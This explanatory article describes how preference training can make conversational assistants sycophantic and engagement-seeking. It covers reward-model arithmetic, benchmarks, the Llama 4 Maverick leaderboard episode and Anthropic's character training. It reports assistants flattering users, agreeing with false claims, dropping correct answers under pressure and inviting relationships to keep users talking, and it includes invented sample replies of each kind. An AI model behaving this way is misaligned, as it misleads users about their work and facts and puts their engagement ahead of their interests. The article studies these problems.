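# Sycophancy and engagement-seeking in conversational assistants: why users are pleased when a system gives a non-generic answer

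## Opinion questions, personality and sycophancy

A conversational assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and each runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. Some of the questions people ask an assistant are opinion questions, which have no correct answer, such as which of two sofas looks better, whether a poem works, whether to forgive a brother, or whether a tax is fair. A model's default answer is the reply it gives most often when nothing in the prompt or settings asks for a particular style. For an opinion question, this tends to be a list of considerations without a verdict.

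Many users are pleased when an assistant gives a non-generic answer, one that takes a position, makes an unusual choice or shows a recognisable manner. If the manner and apparent tastes stay stable, users perceive a personality, whatever produces it. Training an assistant to please users produces these qualities, but it may also produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the facts or merits warrant. It may also produce engagement-seeking, which is behaviour that makes a user more likely to continue or return, whether or not it helps them.

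### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

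The next stage is fine-tuning on example replies. Developers show the model questions followed by good answers, and it continues learning to predict the next word. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose training method became standard, was trained this way on roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their format, so if they hedge on matters of taste, it will probably hedge too.

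The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Fine-tuning trains the assistant towards a given text word by word, while reinforcement learning works on whole replies and also steers the assistant away from bad ones. Lambert credits this stage with much of what users notice as style, including warmth and tone.

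Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and much of it uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Opinion questions, such as whether a sofa is ugly, have no such check, so the reward still has to come from somebody's preferences or from written criteria that another model applies.

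### How a slight preference becomes a fixed score

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns scores into chances. If reply a has the score r_a and reply b the score r_b, the chance that a person prefers a is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula's predicted chances fit the choices people made.

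Suppose raters compare many pairs of replies that differ only in that one compliments the user, and they choose the complimentary reply 55% of the time. The difference in reward that fits these choices is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The reward model therefore scores the complimentary reply about 0.20 higher in every pair, even though raters chose the plain reply in nearly half of them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training then changes the assistant's replies. Developers usually train for high reward while penalising the assistant for drifting far from its starting point. Under ideal conditions, this multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting point. A reward gap of 0.20 therefore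 multiplies the odds of the complimentary reply by exp(0.20β). As β rises, a narrow majority preference among raters becomes near-uniform behaviour in the assistant. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the compliment appears 55 per cent of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters, 73 per cent at β = 5, 88 per cent at β = 10 and 98 per cent at β = 20.

Real training is more complicated, because other features of a reply also affect its reward, and there is little to amplify if the starting model almost never produces the favoured kind of reply. A joke, a numbered list or a blunt opinion with the same advantage as flattery would spread in the same way. The same arithmetic may also help explain why default answers are bland. If half the raters love a blunt verdict and half dislike it, its average advantage over a cautious reply is about zero.

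Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or doubts the model's answer, and used the reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on a large minority of the prompts, roughly 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives more direct evidence of how far preference data explains flattery in a released product.

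### Four replies to one question

A user is planning a novel that opens with the heroine waking from a dream, and asks whether this is a good way to start. Here are four invented replies.

| Kind of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Default | "Opening with a dream can set a mood and hint at your themes. Some readers find it overused, however. It depends on your genre and goals." |
| Frank and distinctive | "I'd cut it. A dream asks readers to care about something and then takes it away. Open with her missing the bus." |
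| Sycophantic | "What a brilliant opening! You have a true writer's instinct, and readers will be hooked from the first line." |
| Relationship-seeking | "I'm so glad you brought this to me. First pages make me nervous too! Promise you'll come back tonight and tell me what she dreams?" |

The frank reply is the most distinctive of the four as advice, and it contains no flattery. In it, the assistant tells the user that the plan is wrong, explains why and suggests something odd and specific instead. The sycophantic reply is enthusiastic but so generic that it would suit a very different opening or, with two words changed, a business plan. Relationship-seeking behaviour invites a social bond through self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest, and the reply of that kind does not judge the opening.

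ChatGPT users seem to have noticed that flattery is generic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who detect it by its stock superlatives, or by submitting their own writing when they already know how good it is. Some pretend to be a different person to see whether the verdict changes.

That last trick helps show whether the assistant changed its opinion to suit the user, which a single reply cannot show. The frank verdict on the dream might be sycophantic if the user had earlier mentioned hating dream sequences and the assistant would otherwise have approved. An assistant with a distinctive voice can agree with the user as easily as disagree. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) measure this by giving a model the same moral conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once in a neutral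 third-person version, and checking whether the model judges the user more leniently in the first. A score of 0.5 means that the perspective makes no difference. Three commercial models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

Isley and colleagues also distinguish deferring to a view from acknowledging it. In their example, a user likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too. The model can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still call it flawed, or it can coldly tell the user they are wrong to like it. Both replies express an independent judgement, but only the first is pleasant to receive.

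### Forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. An assistant may agree with a false claim, for instance by planning a trip around the user's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may give way under pressure, apologising and changing a correct answer when the user writes "Are you sure?" It may give unearned praise to the person or their work, as in the reply about the writer's instinct. It may also validate a person's conduct, for instance by telling someone who has read a partner's private messages that anybody would have done the same.

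False claims and abandoned answers are the easiest forms of sycophancy to test because they can be compared with a correct answer, so researchers have studied them more than sycophancy on opinion questions. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with assistants openly giving in to users on verifiable matters. Thirty covered open agreement with the user's opinions, 12 covered explicit praise, and one covered implicit flattery, such as lowering the standard for a user's work.

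Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers found that a model had separate internal representations for agreement and praise, and could turn one up or down without the other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) therefore uses a language model to rate each conversation separately for agreement and flattery, from 1 to 9. Instructions that made the chatbots more sycophantic raised both scores in every task, so the two often increase together even though they are distinct.

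### The dispute over the word

Results conflict because "sycophancy" covers so many behaviours. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) whose rankings differ but may both be correct. SycEval tests whether a model abandons factual answers when a user objects, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. Gemini ranks as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice.

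The same researchers surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed a good deal when rating 24 behaviours. As a group they recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but gave near-neutral ratings to deference that shows only in tone or in softened criticism. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) likewise calls the research fragmented, and criticises the usual classifications for leaving out emotion.

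Measures of sycophancy can also err in the opposite direction, by counting good manners as flattery. Isley and colleagues took human comments telling people that they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them in a more receptive style, one that acknowledges the other person's view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9 per cent of cases, yet common measures of social sycophancy scored them as markedly more sycophantic than the originals. In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. So when users like a reply that a benchmark scores as sycophantic, they may be responding to its tact.

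In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that flattery is something people perceive, but none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived it. Researchers instead gave the model a fictional user profile, asked it whether it was sure, planted misleading words or images, or had a second model act as judge. Batzner and colleagues suggest using a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has measured perception.

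*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this. In the study, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. People who rated the chatbot as more excited were more willing to use it themselves, with correlations of about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations were about −0.2 for obsequiousness and close to zero for uncritical agreement. People seem to enjoy enthusiasm and dislike fawning, at least when the fawning is directed at someone else.

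Readers easily distinguished a chatbot instructed to flatter the user from one instructed to challenge the user. The effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, was 2.32 in the second study, where 0.8 counts as large. But with only these two groups, an apparent effect of flattery may really be an effect of being contradicted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore adds a neutral group, whose assistant neither agrees nor disagrees with the user, and keeps the instructions on tone the same for every group.

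However, users' perception is a limited test of sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 of them noticed no difference. One participant blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions. If sycophancy existed only where users perceived it, half of these people would not have encountered any. A definition based on what the facts or merits warrant includes such cases, but it requires deciding what is warranted, which for an opinion question is partly a matter of opinion.

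### Engagement and usefulness

A useful answer often ends the conversation. Someone who learns which fuse has blown closes the window and goes to the fuse box. The same person may come back next week because the answer worked, so return visits alone cannot distinguish a helpful assistant from an engagement-seeking one. Engagement in a task also differs from wanting to keep chatting. Participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for engagement in the task and for their own sense of improvement.

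In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some ChatGPT users read the assistant's closing remarks as people-pleasing meant to keep them talking. Developers address this problem in their published rules. Among the rules that Ye and colleagues collected, Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude favoured the response least intended to build a relationship with the user, and the 2026 version warns against sycophancy and "excessive engagement" in the same sentence. The frank reply about the novel follows both rules, which the relationship-seeking reply breaks.

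## Why a distinctive answer pleases: Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

### How alike default answers are

A distinctive answer stands out because default answers are so alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity using requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. They kept 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as requests for a slogan, a story or a guess about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies per request from each model, with sampling randomness set high.

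The researchers compared replies by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how close the lists were. Identical replies would score 1, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its replies averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Replies from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two of the Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

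These scores probably exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length even when their ideas differ. They compared replies with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for this overlap.

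The ideas also repeat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the replies included a river. The rest used many other images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people might well say "river" too. Nobody has a good human comparison yet. The researchers tried to collect one online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

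People also disagree about which answers are good. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each reply or pair of replies. On some pairs the raters split almost evenly across all the options. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed and where they liked the replies about equally. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will favour that answer.

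### How a taste for typical text narrows the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process, and the researchers suspected that this also makes raters favour typical text. They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each reply was by the average probability that a base model gave to its words.

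In *Verbalized Sampling*, raters tended to find the more typical of two replies more helpful. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied a reply's odds of being preferred by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models was used to measure typicality. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival was therefore 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than one that was one standard deviation less typical. The replies were equally correct, but the more typical ones may also have been clearer or better organised, and raters may have rewarded that.

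A second test gives weaker support. Five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred reply in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four preference datasets. The researchers did not match these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets.

Even a mild taste for typical text can narrow a model's answers considerably. Suppose the reward for a reply is its real merit plus a bonus for being typical:

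r = merit + α log p

Here p is the reply's probability before this training, and α is how much raters favour typical text. As before, training multiplies p by exp(βr). Putting the two together gives

new probability ∝ p^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × merit)

When two replies have equal merit, only the first factor can make one more likely than the other. Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about coffee, and before this training the model is three times as likely to say that the coffee got mugged as to say that cold brew is coffee on a gap year. If αβ is 1, training raises the ratio from 3 to 3², or 9. If αβ is 3, the ratio becomes 3⁴, or 81, and the model will choose the mugging joke over the other nearly every time. The measured α can't be used to predict the size of this effect in a real assistant, because the researchers estimated α from the average probability per word fragment, while the formula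 uses the probability of the whole reply.

The sameness has other possible explanations. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions shared training data and text that models have copied from one another. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the sameness to the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting point, on the grounds that this penalty makes the model give majority opinions too much weight. All of these causes could operate at once.

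Models can still give unusual answers, and changing the prompt can bring some of them back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several replies along with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers works about as well or better. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the share of replies with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, counting only replies that could be sorted by idea.

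### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can also train a model to have a more striking manner, and one public leaderboard gives them a reason to. On Arena (called LMArena in 2025 and Chatbot Arena before that), anyone can type a prompt and read replies from two anonymous models. The user can vote for one reply, and the site then reveals both models' names. The site ranks models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry formula.

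Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not release. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

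LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests, which show it giving long, heavily formatted replies with many emojis. *Personality and Persuasion*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a contest in which the user asked for a riddle whose answer is 3.145. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a dull riddle that worked. The user voted for the experimental Maverick, which called the request "A very nice challenge!" and wrote a long, chatty riddle that made no sense.

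One vote proves little, but evaluators have made similar choices under more controlled conditions. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that evaluators rated those with factual errors higher than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at once that an answer is long and friendly, but checking its solution to a riddle takes some effort.

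It is harder to say how much of the gap between second and 32nd place came from personality, because Meta did not publish a comparison of versions that differed only in manner, and The Decoder notes that small differences in score separated many of the models. The released version was fairly capable for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at release on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, but voters do not appear to have been simply rejecting an incompetent assistant.

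Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private Meta variants on the arena in the run-up to the release. Choosing the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even if all of them are equally good, because scores based on a limited number of votes contain random error. If that error is typically 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points too high on average. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and the arena's organisers disputed some of the figures.

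Meta had disclosed the difference in fine print, describing the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company tries "all types of custom variants" (*Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on the questions in benchmark tests, and attributed the models' uneven performance to early technical problems.

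In a statement that the independent researcher Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena also promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and change its policies. Entering a special version had not clearly broken the rules. The high score did little for the model's reputation. A year later, Fortune (2026) recalled that critics had "widely panned" Llama 4.

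### How a leaderboard adjusts for style

The arena already had a way to correct for some of this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024. An ordinary ranking explains each vote by the strengths of the two models alone. The adjusted ranking adds a term for how the two replies look:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b + w × z)))

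Here s_a and s_b are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their replies, and w is how much voters care about that difference. The original version has four such terms, for length, headings, bold text and lists.

The calculation starts by measuring z for each vote. For length, z is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their combined length. Replies of 500 and 520 word fragments have a z of only 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 have a z of 0.33. The second gap counts for more because readers are much more likely to notice it.

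Next, a computer finds the strengths and weights that together best fit all the votes. It can separate strength from style because the same model writes long replies to some prompts and short replies to others. If a model wins more often when its reply is longer, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length. The site then ranks the models by their strengths alone.

Suppose model A usually writes replies of 600 tokens, model B writes replies of 200, and A wins 60 per cent of the votes. The length difference z is 400/800, or 0.5. If the length weight w is also 0.5, length adds 0.25 to A's log-odds of winning. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the difference in strength accounts for the remaining 0.16 or so. With replies of equal length, A would win about 54 per cent of the time.

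Length had by far the largest effect in the original analysis. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. It still ranked far above the released version, so length and formatting explain only part of its appeal.

In 2025 the site also tested adjustments for emojis and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) used a language model to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these adjustments, the experimental Maverick fell again in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. In Arena's data, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, but only 54 per cent of the time. The researchers think this is because some users ask a model to insult them, with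 prompts such as "Roast me", and are disappointed when it refuses.

The adjustment corrects only for qualities that someone has chosen to measure. "Very positive" covers both a cheerful explanation of photosynthesis and lavish praise for a bad poem, so the tone score cannot isolate flattery. If flattery wins votes for reasons other than its cheerful tone, the calculation counts those wins as part of the model's strength. It also counts wins from confident mistakes that voters fail to notice.

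The adjustment can also remove too much. If an answer is longer because it covers something the other one left out, the adjustment removes some of the credit for quality as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials. Until then, the adjusted ranking is not obviously the more accurate one.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, checked this with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability any better. A reply with one standard deviation more emojis had only about 3 per cent better odds of winning. The emojis in Maverick's replies may have mattered less than the enthusiasm that came with them, or French voters may have different tastes.

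No adjustment changes who votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data depend on people choosing to visit the site and to vote. People who enjoy comparing chatbots may like a showy answer more than someone who needs help with a letter to their landlord would.

### Typical wording and a lively manner

Raters' preference for typical text is compatible with arena voters putting such an unusual assistant in second place, because the two findings concern different qualities. Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable the words were, and a lively reply can be very predictable. "A very nice challenge!" is a stock phrase, as are most of the superlatives by which ChatGPT users recognise flattery. The experimental Maverick had an unusual manner compared with other models, but not necessarily unusual ideas. An assistant could satisfy both groups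 by expressing a common idea, such as comparing time to a river, in a lively style with emojis.

The HelpSteer analysis compared replies with equal correctness ratings, whereas arena voters bring their own prompts and may be judging accuracy, tone and length together. Arena voters also see two replies side by side, which makes differences in manner easy to notice. Someone using an assistant at home sees only one reply and has to compare it with typical replies from memory.

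In Compar:IA, replies with more varied vocabulary won more often. Their odds of winning were about 17 per cent better for each standard deviation of variety, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46. This doesn't necessarily contradict the taste for typical text, because the measure only counts how many different words appear in each stretch of 50, and a writer can avoid repetition while using very ordinary words.

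This explanation fits the evidence but needs a direct test. Researchers could calculate how typical each arena reply is, as Zhang and colleagues did for HelpSteer, and check whether typical replies still win when tone and length are equal. They could also offer voters different ideas, such as a river and a pickpocket, in equally cheerful prose.

### Why people might enjoy a non-generic answer

Novelty is the simplest explanation. Someone who has often seen time compared to a river may be delighted to see it compared to a pickpocket. Default answers are so alike that this is plausible, but it is still conjecture, because the arena analyses do not measure whether a reply was new to the person who voted for it. If novelty is the reason, the pleasure should fade as the user gets used to the assistant's style. A single blind vote cannot show this because it does not measure how the voter would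 feel after continued use.

People may also like feeling that the assistant is paying attention to them. A long reply that starts by praising the request can seem to come from somebody who cares. The preference for positive tone is consistent with this, but a very cheerful reply can still ignore what the user asked.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested something closer to attention, namely whether people gave higher ratings to replies that resembled their self-descriptions. The association was −0.01, practically zero, while length had the strongest association of any feature. Resemblance is a crude measure, because a reply can make someone feel noticed without repeating anything from their profile. Longer experiments provide better evidence. In those, some users chose an assistant that they felt "understood" them, and some perceived personalisation in an assistant that had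 no memory of them.

A distinctive answer may also please because a reply that commits to a position can seem more honest than one that lists considerations, whether or not it is. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for traits associated with winning votes. They had a language model pick which reply in each pair showed more of a trait, and compared its choices with the human votes. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trait does not predict which reply won.

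| The reply that... | Score on arena votes |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is longer | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| admits more uncertainty or limits | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |

These associations are all weak, but they suggest that voters like confidence and dislike evasion. Voters may not care much about opinions themselves, since phrases that mark a viewpoint had an association of only 0.01 with ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They also slightly disfavour admissions of uncertainty, which are often the most candid part of a reply. So voters may be responding to a confident tone, which an assistant can adopt while telling users whatever they want to hear.

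Follow-up questions had a negative score. Ending each reply with a question may keep the conversation going, but arena voters do not seem to enjoy it. What pleases people in a single vote can therefore differ from what makes them continue.

Finally, some replies are more entertaining. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted Chatbot Arena conversations by topic and looked for the preferences distinctive to each. Humour and innovation stood out in the arts and humanities, which made up about 17 per cent of the data, and a preference for humour was almost absent elsewhere. The "Roast me" votes also fit the idea that users value entertainment, since it is hard to explain why those users enjoy being insulted by a wish for praise.

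Votes therefore provide some support for the idea that users like entertainment and apparent candour. The evidence for attention is mixed, and there is hardly any direct evidence for novelty. But the vote analyses are all correlational, and most combine opinion questions with requests for code and facts. A funny reply might also be longer, warmer and more confident than its rival, and one vote is not enough to tell which of these qualities the user enjoyed.

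## Training an assistant to have views: Claude 3

Developers can decide what character an assistant should have and then train it towards that, instead of towards whatever wins votes. The AI company Anthropic first did this with its Claude 3 models. *Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes the method, character training, which aims to give an assistant broad traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness instead of fixed opinions.

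### Four policies for opinion questions

Claude's users disagree about politics, religion and morals, so Anthropic had to decide how the model should respond when a user asks for its view, for example on whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Claude could adopt the view of whoever is asking, telling a vegan that eating meat is wrong and a cattle farmer that it is fine. Anthropic rejected this policy as "pandering and insincere". This form of sycophancy is also hard to catch, because neither user sees the other's answer.

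Claude could hold middle views, such as political centrism or a blend of moral theories. On meat, that might mean advising everyone to eat less. Anthropic objected that a middle view is still a single political and moral view, even if few people would call it extreme. The middle also varies by place, and on meat it is probably different in Delhi than in Buenos Aires.

Models pick up leanings during training, whether or not their developers intend it. Even if Claude professed to have no views, its leanings could affect which arguments about meat it lists first and how much space it gives each one. Anthropic argued that training a model to deny its leanings when asked directly makes it seem more objective than it is.

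Anthropic trained Claude to be honest about the views it leans towards after training, even if the user disagrees, while staying curious about the user's view. It wanted people to know that they were talking to something with biases, not an infallible source of truth. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, such a model might say that it finds the argument from animal suffering fairly strong, and then explain what makes it hesitate.

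Under this policy, Anthropic does not have to choose most of the views itself. It said that it sometimes encouraged particular values but tried to avoid narrow opinions, and it raised the possibility of letting Claude form its own considered views. The traits it published include a willingness to look at things from many angles while still disagreeing with views that seem unethical, extreme or mistaken, and a refusal to say things just because people want to hear them.

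Anthropic had previously trained models to say that they were not sentient, or to avoid the subject. In the traits for Claude 3, it wrote only that questions about sentience are hard and uncertain. Another trait describes Claude as wanting a warm relationship with users, but also wanting them to understand that an AI cannot develop deep or lasting feelings for them. This should limit relationship-seeking, although its claim about feelings is more definite than Anthropic's position on sentience.

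### How character training works

The method is a variant of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic technique in which a model evaluates replies against written principles in place of human raters. For example, a user might write, "My brother voted for a party I can't stand, so I've stopped speaking to him. That's the right thing to do, isn't it?"

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. The relevant one here is the refusal to say things just because people want to hear them.
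2. Claude writes many user messages that bear on each trait. The message about the brother could be one of them.
3. Claude reads the traits and writes several replies to each message. One reply might praise the user's principles. Another might observe that some people put family first and others put their values first. A third might say, "I'd ring him. You can think his vote was badly wrong and still want him at your wedding."
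4. Claude ranks the replies by how well they fit the traits. It would probably put the third reply first and the praise last.
5. Anthropic trains a preference model, which is another name for a reward model, on the rankings. A ranking of three replies contains three comparisons: third over second, third over first, and second over first.

The preference model can then score new replies during reinforcement learning. By the end, the assistant should show the traits without being given the list. Claude sees the traits when it writes every candidate reply, so few would be as fawning as the first one here, and the ranking mostly separates good fits from slightly better ones.

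The formula used to show how a slight preference for compliments can become constant flattery also applies here. Anthropic gave no figure, but suppose for illustration that Claude ranks the frank reply above the balanced one for 90 per cent of questions like this. The difference in score is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the frank one appears 90 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 2. A 55 per cent preference among human raters needed a β of 20 to have nearly as much effect. A judge that applies a written trait consistently can therefore change an assistant's manner much faster than raters with divided tastes.

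No user takes part in these steps, so the reward does not directly measure whether anyone enjoyed the answer. Human taste still influences the training through the list of traits, and Anthropic's researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. They did not want Claude to treat the traits as strict rules. Claude ranks the answers itself, so its existing idea of open-mindedness also shapes the result.

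Many people told Anthropic that Claude 3 was more engaging and interesting to talk to. The company thought character training might be part of the reason, but said that making the model engaging had not been the main goal of the training and that "an excessive desire to be engaging" seemed an undesirable trait. These reports are weak evidence that people like a model with character, because Claude 3 also differed from earlier models in many other ways and Anthropic did not describe a comparison with a version without character training.

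### An open version

Anthropic has not published its full character training method, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a version that other researchers can run. The team trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including humorous, poetic, loving, sycophantic and malicious assistants.

For each persona, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given these statements and answered a set of prompts, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then trained the small model to favour the larger model's replies over its own, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

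Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these texts as well. The reflections added details that were not in the statements. For example, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote in a biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

The training mostly changed the models' manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the Llama personas all declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone. To measure the change more broadly, Maiya and colleagues told a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without revealing which it had chosen. A second model then judged which trait the reply showed. They used 25,000 of these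 choices to rate about 150 traits by how readily the model chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models' preferences for and against particular traits also became stronger.

The new character was fairly hard to remove. When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing, those given a persona only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models kept theirs more reliably. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said, "Tell me more," and the trained model wrote the next reply. The researchers scored how well a classifier could recognise the intended persona in that second reply, with 1 as a perfect score. Models trained without the self-written texts scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and those trained with them scored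 between 0.86 and 0.95.

The training had mixed effects on general ability in Maiya and colleagues' tests, although they conclude that it does little or no harm. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with a persona meant to tell hard truths and to 47.4 with the loving one, with a standard error of about one point. The same two personas raised Qwen's score on a test of common-sense reasoning by more than ten points, and Gemma's TruthfulQA scores did not fall.

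The same procedure also produced an assistant that agrees with everything and excuses the user's mistakes, so the outcome depends heavily on what developers put in the list. The study did not test whether people like these characters. GLM 4.5 Air supplied the model replies and also judged the traits and the coherence of the results, so the judgments may have favoured its own style. The researchers acknowledge that human raters would strengthen the findings.

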